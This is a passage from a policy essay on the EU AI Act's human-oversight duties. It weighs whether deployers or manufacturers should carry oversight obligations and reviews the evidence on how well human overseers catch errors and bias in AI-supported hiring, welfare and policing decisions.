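Corrêa and colleagues note that Article 14 mostly concerns technical measures and does not explicitly mention organisational ones. This risks putting a disproportionate burden on the individual overseer, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". In their view, the deployer's freedom to organise its resources under Article 26(3) comes with an obligation to identify and test the overseer's tasks. Such an obligation would be sensible, but Article 26(3) does not clearly impose it.

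### Safety engineers put instructions last

Machinery safety offers another argument, which campaigners did not use in their papers of 2021 and 2022. ISO 12100, the international standard on the safe design of machinery, requires designers to reduce risk in three steps:

1. **Inherently safe design.** The designer removes the hazard or makes it smaller, for example by reducing the force of a press or placing moving parts out of reach.
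2. **Safeguards and complementary protective measures.** For hazards that remain, the designer adds guards, sensors that stop the machine when a hand comes too close, or an emergency stop.
3. **Information for use.** The designer warns users about the remaining risks through signs, signals and the manual.

The order matters because a guard protects even a tired or careless worker, while a warning helps only if the worker reads, remembers and obeys it. Under the standard, a designer may not use a warning in place of a safer design or a guard.

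Article 9 of the AI Act sets out a similar sequence for providers of high-risk systems. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must then mitigate and control the risks they cannot eliminate. Finally, they must give deployers the information required by Article 13 and, where appropriate, training. The wording implies the same order, although the article does not expressly prohibit a provider from using information in place of better design.

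The provider of the CV-ranking tool could apply all three steps to the risk that the tool marks women down. It could remove information that reveals an applicant's sex and test whether the tool still ranks women lower. It could program the tool so that a recruiter cannot close a vacancy without opening twenty randomly chosen low-ranked CVs. If it did neither, it could advise recruiters in the manual to look at some low-ranked CVs, which would be the weakest protection of the three.

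If the law only required deployers to follow the manual, all their oversight duties would come from the third step, and lawmakers would be relying on the kind of measure that safety engineers trust least. ISO 12100 also lists safe working procedures, supervision and training as protective measures for the machine's user to take, separately from the designer's three steps. By analogy, a deployer should have its own responsibility for organising oversight, with the manual as one source of information.

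Supporters of provider duties can use the same ranking against this argument. A recruiter who checks the tool's output has to stay attentive, so the check is more like a warning than a guard. A safety engineer would ask the provider to improve the tool before asking the employer to supervise it more closely. They are largely right. The ranking shows that lawmakers should not rely on manuals, but it supports stricter design duties more strongly than a duty on deployers. The case for the deployer's duty is strongest for the risks that remain after the provider has done everything feasible.

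### Nobody may have broken the law

An employer that follows a lax manual may not have breached any duty. An applicant harmed by poor oversight could complain about the provider instead, but has probably never dealt with it and may not know its name. The provider can also respond that its manual called for review.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, discussing the draft's ban on social scoring by public authorities, expected vendors to blame their customers for bad outcomes and customers to claim that the score had never fully determined the decision. This could leave nobody clearly liable. The EDPB and EDPS identified a related "blind spot" in the draft, which did not refer to the individuals affected by an AI system.

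Vague duties may also put the blame on the wrong person. Corrêa and colleagues argue that accountability is misplaced when the law gives people responsibilities they lack the capacity to carry out. In the CV example, the employer could blame the recruiter for missing a good candidate, even though the employer allowed only one afternoon for the review. A direct duty would make the employer answer for that decision.

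The main reply is that other laws apply alongside the AI Act. The EDPB and EDPS stressed that a CE marking does not make the use of personal data lawful, so an employer remains responsible under data protection law even if it follows every instruction. Discrimination law binds the employer too. These laws narrow the gap considerably but do not close it. If the tool marks an applicant down because it misread the dates on a CV, and not because of sex or ethnicity, the applicant has no claim under discrimination law. A duty to provide adequate oversight would also cover that error.

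Edwards raised a different and serious difficulty for a direct duty, which is that deployers may not control the systems they use. A government department may buy a service built on a cloud company's model, which in turn uses a start-up's training software and an academic's algorithm. The department may have no access to the model or the training data, and no legal right to change the system. Edwards therefore opposed making the deployer solely responsible, and criticised a Council draft that would have removed liability from providers of general-purpose AI. Edwards argued that responsibility should be joint and should depend on who has the power to make changes at each stage. On this view, a direct duty is justified if it adds to the provider's duties, but would do harm if it replaced them.

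### What the Act granted and what its critics still want

The 2024 Act met several of these demands. It uses the term "deployer", as the Ada Lovelace Institute had recommended in *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI* (2022), to distinguish the organisation using a system from the people the system affects. Article 26(2) requires deployers themselves to assign suitable overseers. The 114 civil society organisations had also asked for a right to an explanation and a way to complain to national authorities. The Act provides both, although the right to an explanation covers only certain decisions.

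Lawmakers accepted other demands mainly for public bodies. During the final negotiations, Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023) called on all deployers, public and private, to publish an impact assessment before each deployment of a high-risk system and to register its use. The Act requires an assessment from far fewer deployers. Public authorities must register their use of most Annex III systems and include a summary of the assessment, but police, migration and border authorities register in a non-public part of the database. A private employer does not have to register its use of the CV-ranking tool, so a campaign group cannot use the database to find out which companies rank applicants with the tool.

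The 114 organisations wanted deployers to have a general duty to verify that a system complies before they use it, but the Act does not impose one. It instead requires importers and distributors to make certain checks. Lawmakers also did not accept the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal to classify systems by their "reasonably foreseeable purpose" rather than the purpose the provider states.

The criticisms published in 2025 concern the duty that lawmakers adopted. Corrêa and colleagues object that the provider still identifies the oversight measures and the Act treats the deployer as "a mere executor". They also criticise the lack of rules on how long oversight should last. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2), read with Article 14, already obliges deployers to make overseers aware of automation bias where they control its causes. They want technical standards to refer to the latest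 research on how people work with AI, and would ideally hold deployers to those standards too.

Laux and Ruschemeier aimed their proposal at standards partly because they thought lawmakers were unlikely to amend the Act soon. Lawmakers did amend it a year later, but left Article 26 unchanged. The Commission could explain in its forthcoming guidelines that "necessary support" includes enough time to review the output. But only new legislation could oblige a provider and a deployer to agree on oversight measures before first use, or prohibit an employer from punishing a recruiter who overrules the tool.

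## The case for leaving oversight duties mainly with the manufacturer

In 2021 the European Commission considered but rejected an option that would have put more of the burden on organisations that use AI. For systems that mainly endanger fundamental rights, such as hiring tools, providers would have had to document their systems and supply information, while users would have had heavier duties to manage the risks. The Commission reasoned that providers should assess a system's trustworthiness because it depends greatly on how the system is designed and developed. It also reasoned that fundamental rights law already bound users, whereas the gaps in existing law concerned providers.

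The Commission still expected users to carry out and pay for oversight, but its draft let the provider decide what that involved. A milder position is that deployers should have a direct duty, but only over what they control, as in Parliament's amendment 401. An argument can succeed against a broad duty but not a narrow one, so the two positions need to be considered separately.

Industry associations mostly asked for limits on users' duties or complained about burdens in general. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*, a group that included car makers, retailers and software companies wanted any new requirement to reflect "the ability of AI developers, deployers, and users to comply". The group thus set a condition on new duties but did not reject them. *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles*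 (2023) asked lawmakers to clarify the balance of responsibilities between providers, users and others. Germany's industry federation came closer to opposition in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), where it warned against "obligations that could hamper the adoption of AI", but it was referring to regulation in general rather than oversight.

Governments were also divided. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) collects comments from seventeen of them on the Commission's draft. Poland and Czechia worried about duplicated or excessive duties on users, while Spain wanted a stricter duty to keep logs, with a minimum period. Denmark, in comments that the Council of the EU (2021) circulated under the same title, agreed that "obligations should follow the right actor in the value chain". A year later the governments adopted a direct duty to assign competent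 overseers, so any doubts they had in 2021 were not opposition in principle.

### The manufacturer knows the product best

The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), the template for EU product law, gives the classic version of this argument. Because the manufacturer has "detailed knowledge of the design and production process", it is best placed to carry out the conformity assessment, which should remain its obligation alone. It also takes full responsibility for the product's conformity by affixing the CE marking. An employer that buys a CE-marked tool can fairly expect not to have to repeat the manufacturer's work.

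The argument is strong for the CV-ranking tool. The provider knows which CVs the model learned from and can test it on thousands of applications. The employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job, so even a diligent recruiter may see no sign that the tool is wrong. The provider is also more likely to know what kinds of errors the tool makes. An employer that designs its own checks might have recruiters study the ten highest-ranked applicants when the tool's weakness is that it marks down people who have changed careers.

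But the decision's reasoning concerns conformity assessment, which takes place before the sale. The decision deals with the marketing of products and divides duties among manufacturers, importers and distributors. Its statement that "certain tasks can be executed only by the manufacturer" is true of testing a model but not of scheduling a recruiter's work.

The decision also lets lawmakers depart from the template where a sector's particular features justify it. Supporters of a manufacturer-centred rule can fairly reply that the decision describes the template as a "clear political commitment" and that each departure needs a justification. Anyone who wants a direct duty on deployers therefore has to give a reason, and a good one is that human oversight happens after the sale, in a workplace the manufacturer has never seen.

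The manufacturer's knowledge of the system is a more convincing argument for better manuals than for leaving oversight mainly to the manufacturer. In 2021, Poland proposed an additional article that would have required suppliers to give more information about a system's features and limits. Such a rule would use the provider's knowledge without making the provider the only judge of how much oversight is enough.

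### Deployers cannot change the system

An employer that rents the CV-ranking tool cannot retrain the model, redesign the screen or inspect the test data. If the tool shows a score without reasons, even a careful recruiter cannot find out what they were. Fining the employer for not knowing them would not prevent the harm. It might also reduce the pressure on the provider, which could respond to complaints by pointing to its customers' duties.

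Asking many customers to compensate for one fault is also wasteful. Suppose 300 employers use the tool and it misreads dates on foreign CVs. The provider can correct the fault once. Otherwise, each employer must discover it, train recruiters to look for it and keep paying them to do so.

In its 2021 comments, Malta applied similar reasoning to companies that build another firm's AI system into their own products. It accepted that these companies should have some due diligence duties, but wanted the main responsibilities for the AI system to fall on the firm that made it. The reasoning should apply more strongly to an employer that buys a finished tool, because the employer has even less influence over the tool's design.

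The principle that responsibility follows control also supports a direct duty on deployers. Under the 2008 decision, anyone who modifies a product in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations, so responsibility moves to whoever made the relevant choice. The principle therefore rules out making deployers responsible for a model's accuracy, but it allows making them responsible for how many hours they give their recruiters.

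The difficult cases have mixed causes. A recruiter may miss a good candidate partly because the manufacturer's screen displays the score in large type and partly because the employer allowed only one afternoon for the review. A duty on only the manufacturer or only the employer would leave one of these causes unaddressed. But if both had duties, an authority would have to decide how much each contributed, which is harder than checking whether somebody followed a manual. Supporters of a manufacturer-centred rule are right to count that as a drawback of sharing responsibility.

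### A deployer could receive conflicting orders

A fuller direct duty to oversee AI could conflict with the provider's instructions. Suppose the manual tells recruiters to look at the tool's ranking of applicants before they open any CV, because the provider tested the tool that way. The employer has read about automation bias and wants recruiters to read some CVs first. Article 26(1) requires the employer to follow the manual, but a fuller direct duty might require it to use the order it considers more effective. An applicant's lawyer could allege a breach whichever order it chose. A duty based on the manual avoids this problem because the employer, the recruiter and the inspector can all consult the same document.

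Denmark warned of a related danger in its 2021 comments. Under Article 28 of the draft, a user that changed a high-risk system's intended purpose, or substantially modified the system, became its provider and had to carry out a new conformity assessment. Denmark feared that small companies could not manage the assessment, and that providers would define the purpose very narrowly to avoid liability for other uses. A user that worked out its own way of using a system might then have taken on duties meant for the manufacturer.

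The final Act reduces this danger. Under Article 25, a change of purpose makes a deployer the provider only if it turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes its provider, but reading twenty additional CVs does not modify the system.

Most extra oversight does not contradict the manufacturer's instructions. A recruiter can follow every instruction and also check a sample of low-ranked applications. Where following the instructions may create a risk, the organisation must already suspend the system, which resolves the conflict.

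In the remaining cases, the manual is safe but the deployer thinks a different procedure would work better. Lawmakers could let deployers add checks freely but require them to consult the provider before replacing a procedure in the manual. The Act contains no such rule. The objection about conflicting orders is therefore fair if a direct duty is vaguely drafted, but weak if the duty covers only staff, time and authority.

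### Small deployers may not be able to afford specialists

A software company can spread a specialist's salary over all its customers. A school that uses AI to mark exams, or a small municipality that uses it to assess benefit claims, may employ nobody who understands error rates. If the law required such bodies to judge for themselves how much oversight is adequate, they might have to hire a consultant.

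The Commission's estimate of what oversight would cost came from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which it had commissioned for the 2021 proposal. The study arrived at €7,764 for each system:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| One tenth of a data scientist's working time for a year | €6,400 |
| Additional software | €500 |
| 27 hours of staff time for hiring, software upgrades and training | €864 |

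The Commission treated the cost of oversight as overwhelmingly the user's and rounded it to between €5,000 and €8,000 a year. The same range appears as a recurring cost per application in *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments. A large bank would hardly notice this cost. A school with three high-risk systems would pay €15,000 to €24,000 a year, which might otherwise cover part of a teacher's salary.

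The figures are less reliable than they appear. The study's researchers warned that their usual method did not suit human oversight, because the results depended too much on assumptions. They did not know how many existing systems lacked adequate oversight, what oversight would count as meaningful, or whether some systems would need a redesign.

The CV-ranking tool shows how much these unknowns matter. At the study's rate of €32 an hour, €6,400 pays for 200 hours. If a recruiter needs 20 hours to read all 400 applications for a vacancy, the money covers ten vacancies. If the recruiter reads only twenty low-ranked CVs, at three minutes each, it covers 200. The cost of oversight therefore depends mostly on how much is required, which the study could not establish.

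### Most of the large cost figures concern providers

The much larger sums that critics of the Act quote are a poor guide to what deployers would pay. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025. The Commission multiplied expected investment in AI by a percentage based on developers' costs, so the total leaves out users' annual oversight costs. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022), a study of costs for small and medium-sized companies, noted that the calculation did not distinguish between providers and users. Intellera itself modelled a provider with 150 employees.

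The widely quoted claim that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025 rests on a calculation that CEPS (2021), a think tank that had worked on the Commission's study, called factually incorrect. The calculation appeared to use the study's highest estimate, apply it to all AI systems instead of only high-risk ones, and leave out the precautions that companies already take. An opinion article, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, put the initial cost for a company with 50 workers that makes a high-risk AI tool at between €320,000 and €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. An employer that buys the tool would bear those costs only through the price it pays.

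These figures may weaken the case for leaving everything with manufacturers, since many manufacturers are small companies too. The Commission acknowledged that small developers of high-risk systems would bear similar costs to large ones. Moving work from deployers to manufacturers would still burden some small businesses, though fewer of them.

The cost argument has a more basic weakness, which is that the Commission made its estimate for its own draft, under which users would already have had to pay for oversight whenever the manual required it. A direct duty adds only the cost of deciding whether the manual is adequate and doing more where it is not. That cost should be modest for a deployer with a good manual. It could be considerable if the manual calls for review "as needed", but a manual-based duty would then save money by letting the deployer leave the system without oversight.

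Small deployers still need help, which lawmakers can provide without exempting them. The 2008 decision advises scaling procedures to a company's size rather than giving small companies general exemptions, partly because customers might conclude that their products were second-rate. Lawmakers could similarly provide model oversight plans for schools or arrange for several municipalities to share specialists. A school that still cannot find anyone able to oversee an exam-marking system has good reason not to use it.

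### What the 2026 changes reveal about cost

The cost argument had considerable political success in 2026. The Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026) described the burden of complying with the Act as "heavier than expected" and attributed this to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. These problems justify giving companies more time, but they have little to do with whether a deployer should assign a competent person to oversee its system.

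Governments' written comments from February 2026 also covered timing and support. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark wanted guidance on the high-risk rules at least six months before they applied. Finland wanted companies and public bodies to have enough notice, and Ireland preferred fixed dates. Estonia objected to moving responsibility for AI literacy from companies to governments. It suggested that governments instead help providers and deployers, especially small ones, develop their staff's skills, and argued that the same solution need not apply to everyone.

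Lawmakers softened the AI literacy duty but did not change Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign competent overseers, so they evidently did not consider that requirement an obvious burden to cut. This is only moderate evidence that deployers can afford it, because the requirement had not yet applied to anyone and no deployer could show lawmakers what compliance had cost.

Pressure to revisit the rules on human oversight may continue. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop, called oversight "a recurring concern" and recommended updating the provisions on it, though its larger criticism was of overlapping laws.

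### Other laws already bind deployers

A bank that uses AI to assess creditworthiness must already satisfy its financial supervisor that it is well governed, and data protection law covers its use of customers' data. A further oversight duty could require the bank to keep a second set of records and answer to a second authority about the same decision. Czechia argued in 2021 that additional requirements could be "overly burdensome" for credit institutions, given their other obligations, and wanted to discuss them as part of banking law. Malta warned that a single breach might lead to fines under both data protection law and the AI Act.

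Poland asked why the draft placed similar obligations on providers, who had to manage risks, and users, who had to carry out a data protection impact assessment. It thought the user's assessment should form part of the provider's risk management. The Commission relied on a similar point when it decided not to propose a fundamental rights impact assessment. It thought the data protection assessment that users of high-risk systems would normally have to do anyway could cover other rights as well. Lawmakers later disagreed, at least for public services, credit and some insurance.

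Duplication is a burden, but lawmakers can reduce it without abandoning the duty. They can let compliance with one law count as compliance with another, as they did for banks' duty to monitor AI systems. They can also let deployers reuse documents, as the 2026 amendments do for impact assessments. Under either method, a bank could show the same oversight plan to its financial supervisor and the AI authority.

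Duplication would be a reason to reject a direct duty altogether only if existing laws required adequate oversight of every high-risk system. The Commission's draft did not rest on that assumption, since it required users to carry out whatever oversight measures the provider indicated. That requirement would also have been unnecessary if other laws already required adequate oversight.

### One rule for the single market

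If each employer has to decide for itself what adequate oversight means, one may ask the provider of the CV-ranking tool for a record of every override, while another may ask for a version that hides the ranking until recruiters have read the CVs. National authorities may also disagree about what counts as "necessary support", and a small provider might then decide not to sell in some countries.

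Yet the Commission's draft would not have given users uniform rules, because Article 29(2) preserved their other obligations under EU and national law. The final Act does the same. Article 2(11) also allows member states to keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. Employers in different countries will therefore have different duties, whatever the manufacturer's instructions require. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius worried instead that the Act's harmonised rules would prevent legitimate national AI policies.

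A single EU rule can bind deployers as well as manufacturers. Article 26(2) has the same wording in every member state, and the Commission can use its guidelines to keep national authorities from interpreting it too differently. Practice would still vary between offices under such guidelines, as it does under a manual that leaves the recruiter to decide when to review the results.

A duty to follow the manufacturer's manual also creates differences in protection. One CV-ranking tool's manual may require recruiters to check twenty low-ranked applications, while a competing tool's manual calls for review "as needed". Both manufacturers are subject to the same provider requirements and can sell throughout the EU. But two people applying for similar jobs in the same town would receive different protection depending on which tool each employer bought.

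## The view that human oversight is over-trusted, and the evidence on overseers

A third group of critics doubts that human overseers can reliably prevent harm. If overseers cannot prevent harm, it does not matter whether the law places the oversight duty on deployers or on manufacturers.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and found evidence that people could not do the job the policies gave them. Green also found that the policies made flawed algorithms look acceptable, because they gave governments a false sense of security. On this view, an oversight rule can do harm, since a city that would otherwise have hesitated to buy an unreliable system may buy it because an official will check the results.

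In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by oversight researchers, reports strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks. A patient may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the approval made it no more accurate. The article calls the AI Act's approach to oversight "at best, empirically naïve". Human review is also quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, according to Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*.

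The critics disagree about the remedy. Green would make public agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) would rely on oversight only where tests show that it prevents harm. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposed in 2023 to keep overseers but design institutions on the assumption that overseers may fail (summarised in EDPS, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

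### The person who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described a further danger, to the overseers themselves. Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

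One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident. Newspapers still blamed "human error", and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

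The blame is sometimes deserved. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, investigators also faulted Uber's design for not adequately ensuring that the driver was paying attention. Elish worries that when people focus on the driver, they overlook others who had as much control or more.

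Green found the same pattern in government. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to wrongly arrest a man, blame shifted to the officers who handled the case. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided they did not treat it as decisive. That made each judge responsible for using the score properly, although the company kept its method secret.

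The AI Act's duty to assign an overseer could have a similar effect, because it gives the employer a particular recruiter to blame when the CV-ranking tool rejects a good candidate. The EDPS recommends looking beyond the individual when something fails. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage.

### How an overseer can add errors

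Walter distinguishes between an overseer's failure to correct wrong advice and an overseer's "correction" of advice that was right. Debates about oversight usually concern missed errors, but wrongful corrections can matter more, because a good system is right far more often than it is wrong, so the overseer has many more chances to change right advice to wrong.

Suppose the CV-ranking tool sorts 10,000 applications into "interview" and "reject" and gets 500 of them wrong. Anna, a recruiter, catches 30% of the errors, which leaves 350, but she also wrongly reverses 4% of the 9,500 correct results, which adds 380. The total is 730 errors, compared with 500 without her. If Ben reviewed the same results, catching 60% of the errors and wrongly reversing 1% of the correct results, the total would be 295.

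| | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Anna (catches 30%, wrongly reverses 4%) | 150 | 380 | 730 |
| Ben (catches 60%, wrongly reverses 1%) | 300 | 95 | 295 |

The general condition is simple. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer catches, and *r* the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly reverses. Oversight removes *c* × *e* errors per case and adds *r* × (1 − *e*). It reduces the number of errors only if

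*c* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*).

When the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, the catch rate must be more than 19 times the wrongful-reversal rate. Anna's is 7.5 times as high, and Ben's is 60 times as high.

An inspector can learn little about the quality of oversight from the number of overrides. Anna overrides the tool 530 times and Ben 395 times, but 72% of her overrides are mistakes, compared with 24% of his. An inspector who only counted overrides might think Anna the more diligent.

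The condition also becomes harder to meet as AI improves. If a new version of the tool is wrong in only 1% of cases, the catch rate must be more than 99 times the wrongful-reversal rate. Ben, working as before, would correct 60 of the 100 errors and add 99, leaving the employer with 139 errors instead of 100.

In-Mind gives the hypothetical example of a hospital whose AI is right in 90% of cases and whose doctors are right in 80%. If the doctors always substitute their own judgement for the AI's, the error rate doubles from 10% to 20%. The doctors can improve on the AI's results only if they know when to defer to it.

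This arithmetic treats all errors as equally harmful, which they may not be. The tool repeats its errors at every employer that uses it, so the same people may be rejected everywhere, while one recruiter's mistakes affect only one employer's applicants. Anna's oversight would reduce total harm if each of the tool's errors did more than about two and a half times as much harm as one of hers. At three times, the total would fall from 1,500 units to 1,430. The totals also don't show whom the errors affect. Ben could cut the overall number of errors by almost half and still miss most of those that affect women.

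### The Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested professionals on a task similar to the CV-ranking tool's. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the applicants' performance. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, among other information. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version ignored both characteristics and was less accurate. For hiring, its accuracy was 84.5%,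 against 91.3% for the generic version.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to work without AI, 474 to use the fair version of the AI and 477 to use the generic one. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well. The researchers warned those who used the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

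The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more than chance. Most would have earned more by always accepting the AI's recommendation.

The AI still changed whom the professionals chose. Without it, they somewhat favoured women. The fair version removed this preference, and the generic version turned it into discrimination against women. The generic version also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals therefore lost most of the benefit of the AI's accuracy, and its discrimination still affected their choices.

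Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. They also concluded that people overrode the fair AI to favour applicants they preferred. Their figures support a more limited version of the second claim. The professionals' personal preferences affected their choices, but about as much with either AI as without one.

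In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said that when making such decisions they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and "may even perpetuate it". This is a fair reading, but the experiment did not test oversight at its best. Nobody assigned the professionals to look for discrimination, and their pay rewarded them for picking high performers. An employer that trained its recruiters to look for bias, and judged them on it, might get better results. The experiment does discredit the cheapest kind of oversight,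 in which an experienced professional sees a warning and then has the final say.

It also gives some support to those who want manufacturers to carry most of the responsibility, because removing gender from the model changed the outcome for women and having an overseer did not.

### Doctors, recruiters and language models

Other experiments found that people followed AI too readily. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The AI Act expects overseers to have expertise, among other qualities, but in this study expertise did not prevent the fall in accuracy.

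Understanding the system may not be enough either. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Walter reports that in a 2022 online experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter, a simple explanation helped more participants notice that an algorithm was biased, but their decisions did not improve on average. Overseers who recognise poor advice may still not know what to do instead.

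Feedback on earlier decisions worked better, helping participants to recognise the bias and make better decisions. Walter expects it to help most where the system, the task and the overseer stay the same. However, recruiters would seldom get feedback on the applicants they reject.

In a more recent University of Washington experiment, people's hiring choices came to reflect the racial bias of AI suggestions, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants made one choice without AI and others with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The researchers simulated the suggestions to control the amount of bias, which they based on their 2024 study of three common AI systems. One intervention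 reduced the bias by only 13%.

The Italian and German professionals mostly ignored the AI, while the American participants and the radiologists made errors by following it, so no single theory of how people treat AI fits these results. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen that partly explains the difference. It found that frontline officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. Such officials are unlikely to catch an AI's error if they would have made the same one themselves.

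This variety also makes warnings less useful than they seem. A warning about automation bias may help a recruiter who trusts the tool too much, but it could lead one who already rejects half of the tool's good suggestions to wrongly reject even more. The employer would have to know which kind of recruiter it has before giving the warning.

Language models have made the overseer's task harder in another way. When ChatGPT was new, an article in The Parliament Magazine cited the millions of users who easily spotted its mistakes as a sign that human oversight can work. The In-Mind article, written later, notes that users find it increasingly difficult to tell whether persuasive AI-generated output is correct. Fewer errors remain, and those that do are harder to recognise. Both changes make an overseer less likely to meet the condition set out above.

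The same article reviews research on people and AI working together and concludes that the combination rarely does better than the AI alone. Where the AI is better than the experts, a joint decision may be slightly better than a person's, but it tends to be less accurate than the AI's. This finding concerns average accuracy, so a particular overseer could still prevent a rare but serious harm.

### What overseers did at work

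Evidence on overseers comes from experiments with simplified tasks and from public authorities, which have used overseers for years. In 2014, for example, Poland introduced a system in job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. It used 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. The roughly 30% in the third group received very little.

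Staff could reject the computer's choice, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. They mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Such a low rate limits what oversight can achieve, however good the staff's judgement. In 10,000 cases, staff would change fewer than 100 results. If the system were wrong in 5% of cases, they could correct at most a fifth of its errors. Nobody knows the real error rate, partly because people can disagree about which group an unemployed person should be in.

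Institutions, rather than the clerks, stopped the system. Campaigners went to court to obtain information about the scoring rules and published the rules. The national audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the way the government had set it up. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019. This supports Green's preference for oversight by institutions, although they took about five years to stop the system.

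Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to question how independent the officers' judgement was. The rate alone doesn't show whether they judged independently, because if the system were right 95% of the time, officers who overrode all of its errors and nothing else would produce the same rate.

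Overconfidence in a system can be easier to demonstrate. Walter cites 2020 research by Fussey and Murray on British police who used live facial recognition. The officers assumed it could correctly identify suspects at three times the actual rate.

There is evidence that American judges make the opposite mistake and overrule algorithms too readily. Human Rights Watch found in 2017 that they commonly overruled algorithmic recommendations in ways that harmed defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimated in 2022 that if the judges had followed the recommendations, far fewer people would have gone to prison, with no loss of public safety. The judges had expertise and full authority to disagree, but their disagreement did not improve outcomes.

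Overseers sometimes succeed too. Walter cites 2020 research by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which people making real decisions, rather than doing a laboratory task, overruled many mistaken recommendations from an algorithm. This is why Walter disagrees with those who would abandon human oversight altogether, and thinks that its value depends on the task, the AI and the overseer's expertise.

### Poor overseers or poor working conditions?

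Supporters of a deployer duty have a serious answer to the critics, which is that employers control some of the causes of failed oversight. Polish clerks, for example, did not override the computer partly because they had no time and feared their supervisors. *How Context Matters* (2025), a study of the same system, identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as factors that shaped what the clerks could do. It criticises earlier research for concentrating on the limits of human thinking.

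Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is an even clearer case of human oversight failing. The system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were supposed to review the notices and could in theory override them. The EDPS notes that they had both the power and the understanding to intervene. But managers set performance targets that rewarded the number of notices, which gave employees a reason not to intervene, and many processed the notices without a proper review.

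Green accepts that conditions matter. He told the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, according to the Ford School (2025), where he teaches. If oversight has failed mainly where employers made it almost impossible, its record is weak evidence of how well it would work under a duty to provide enough time, training and protection.

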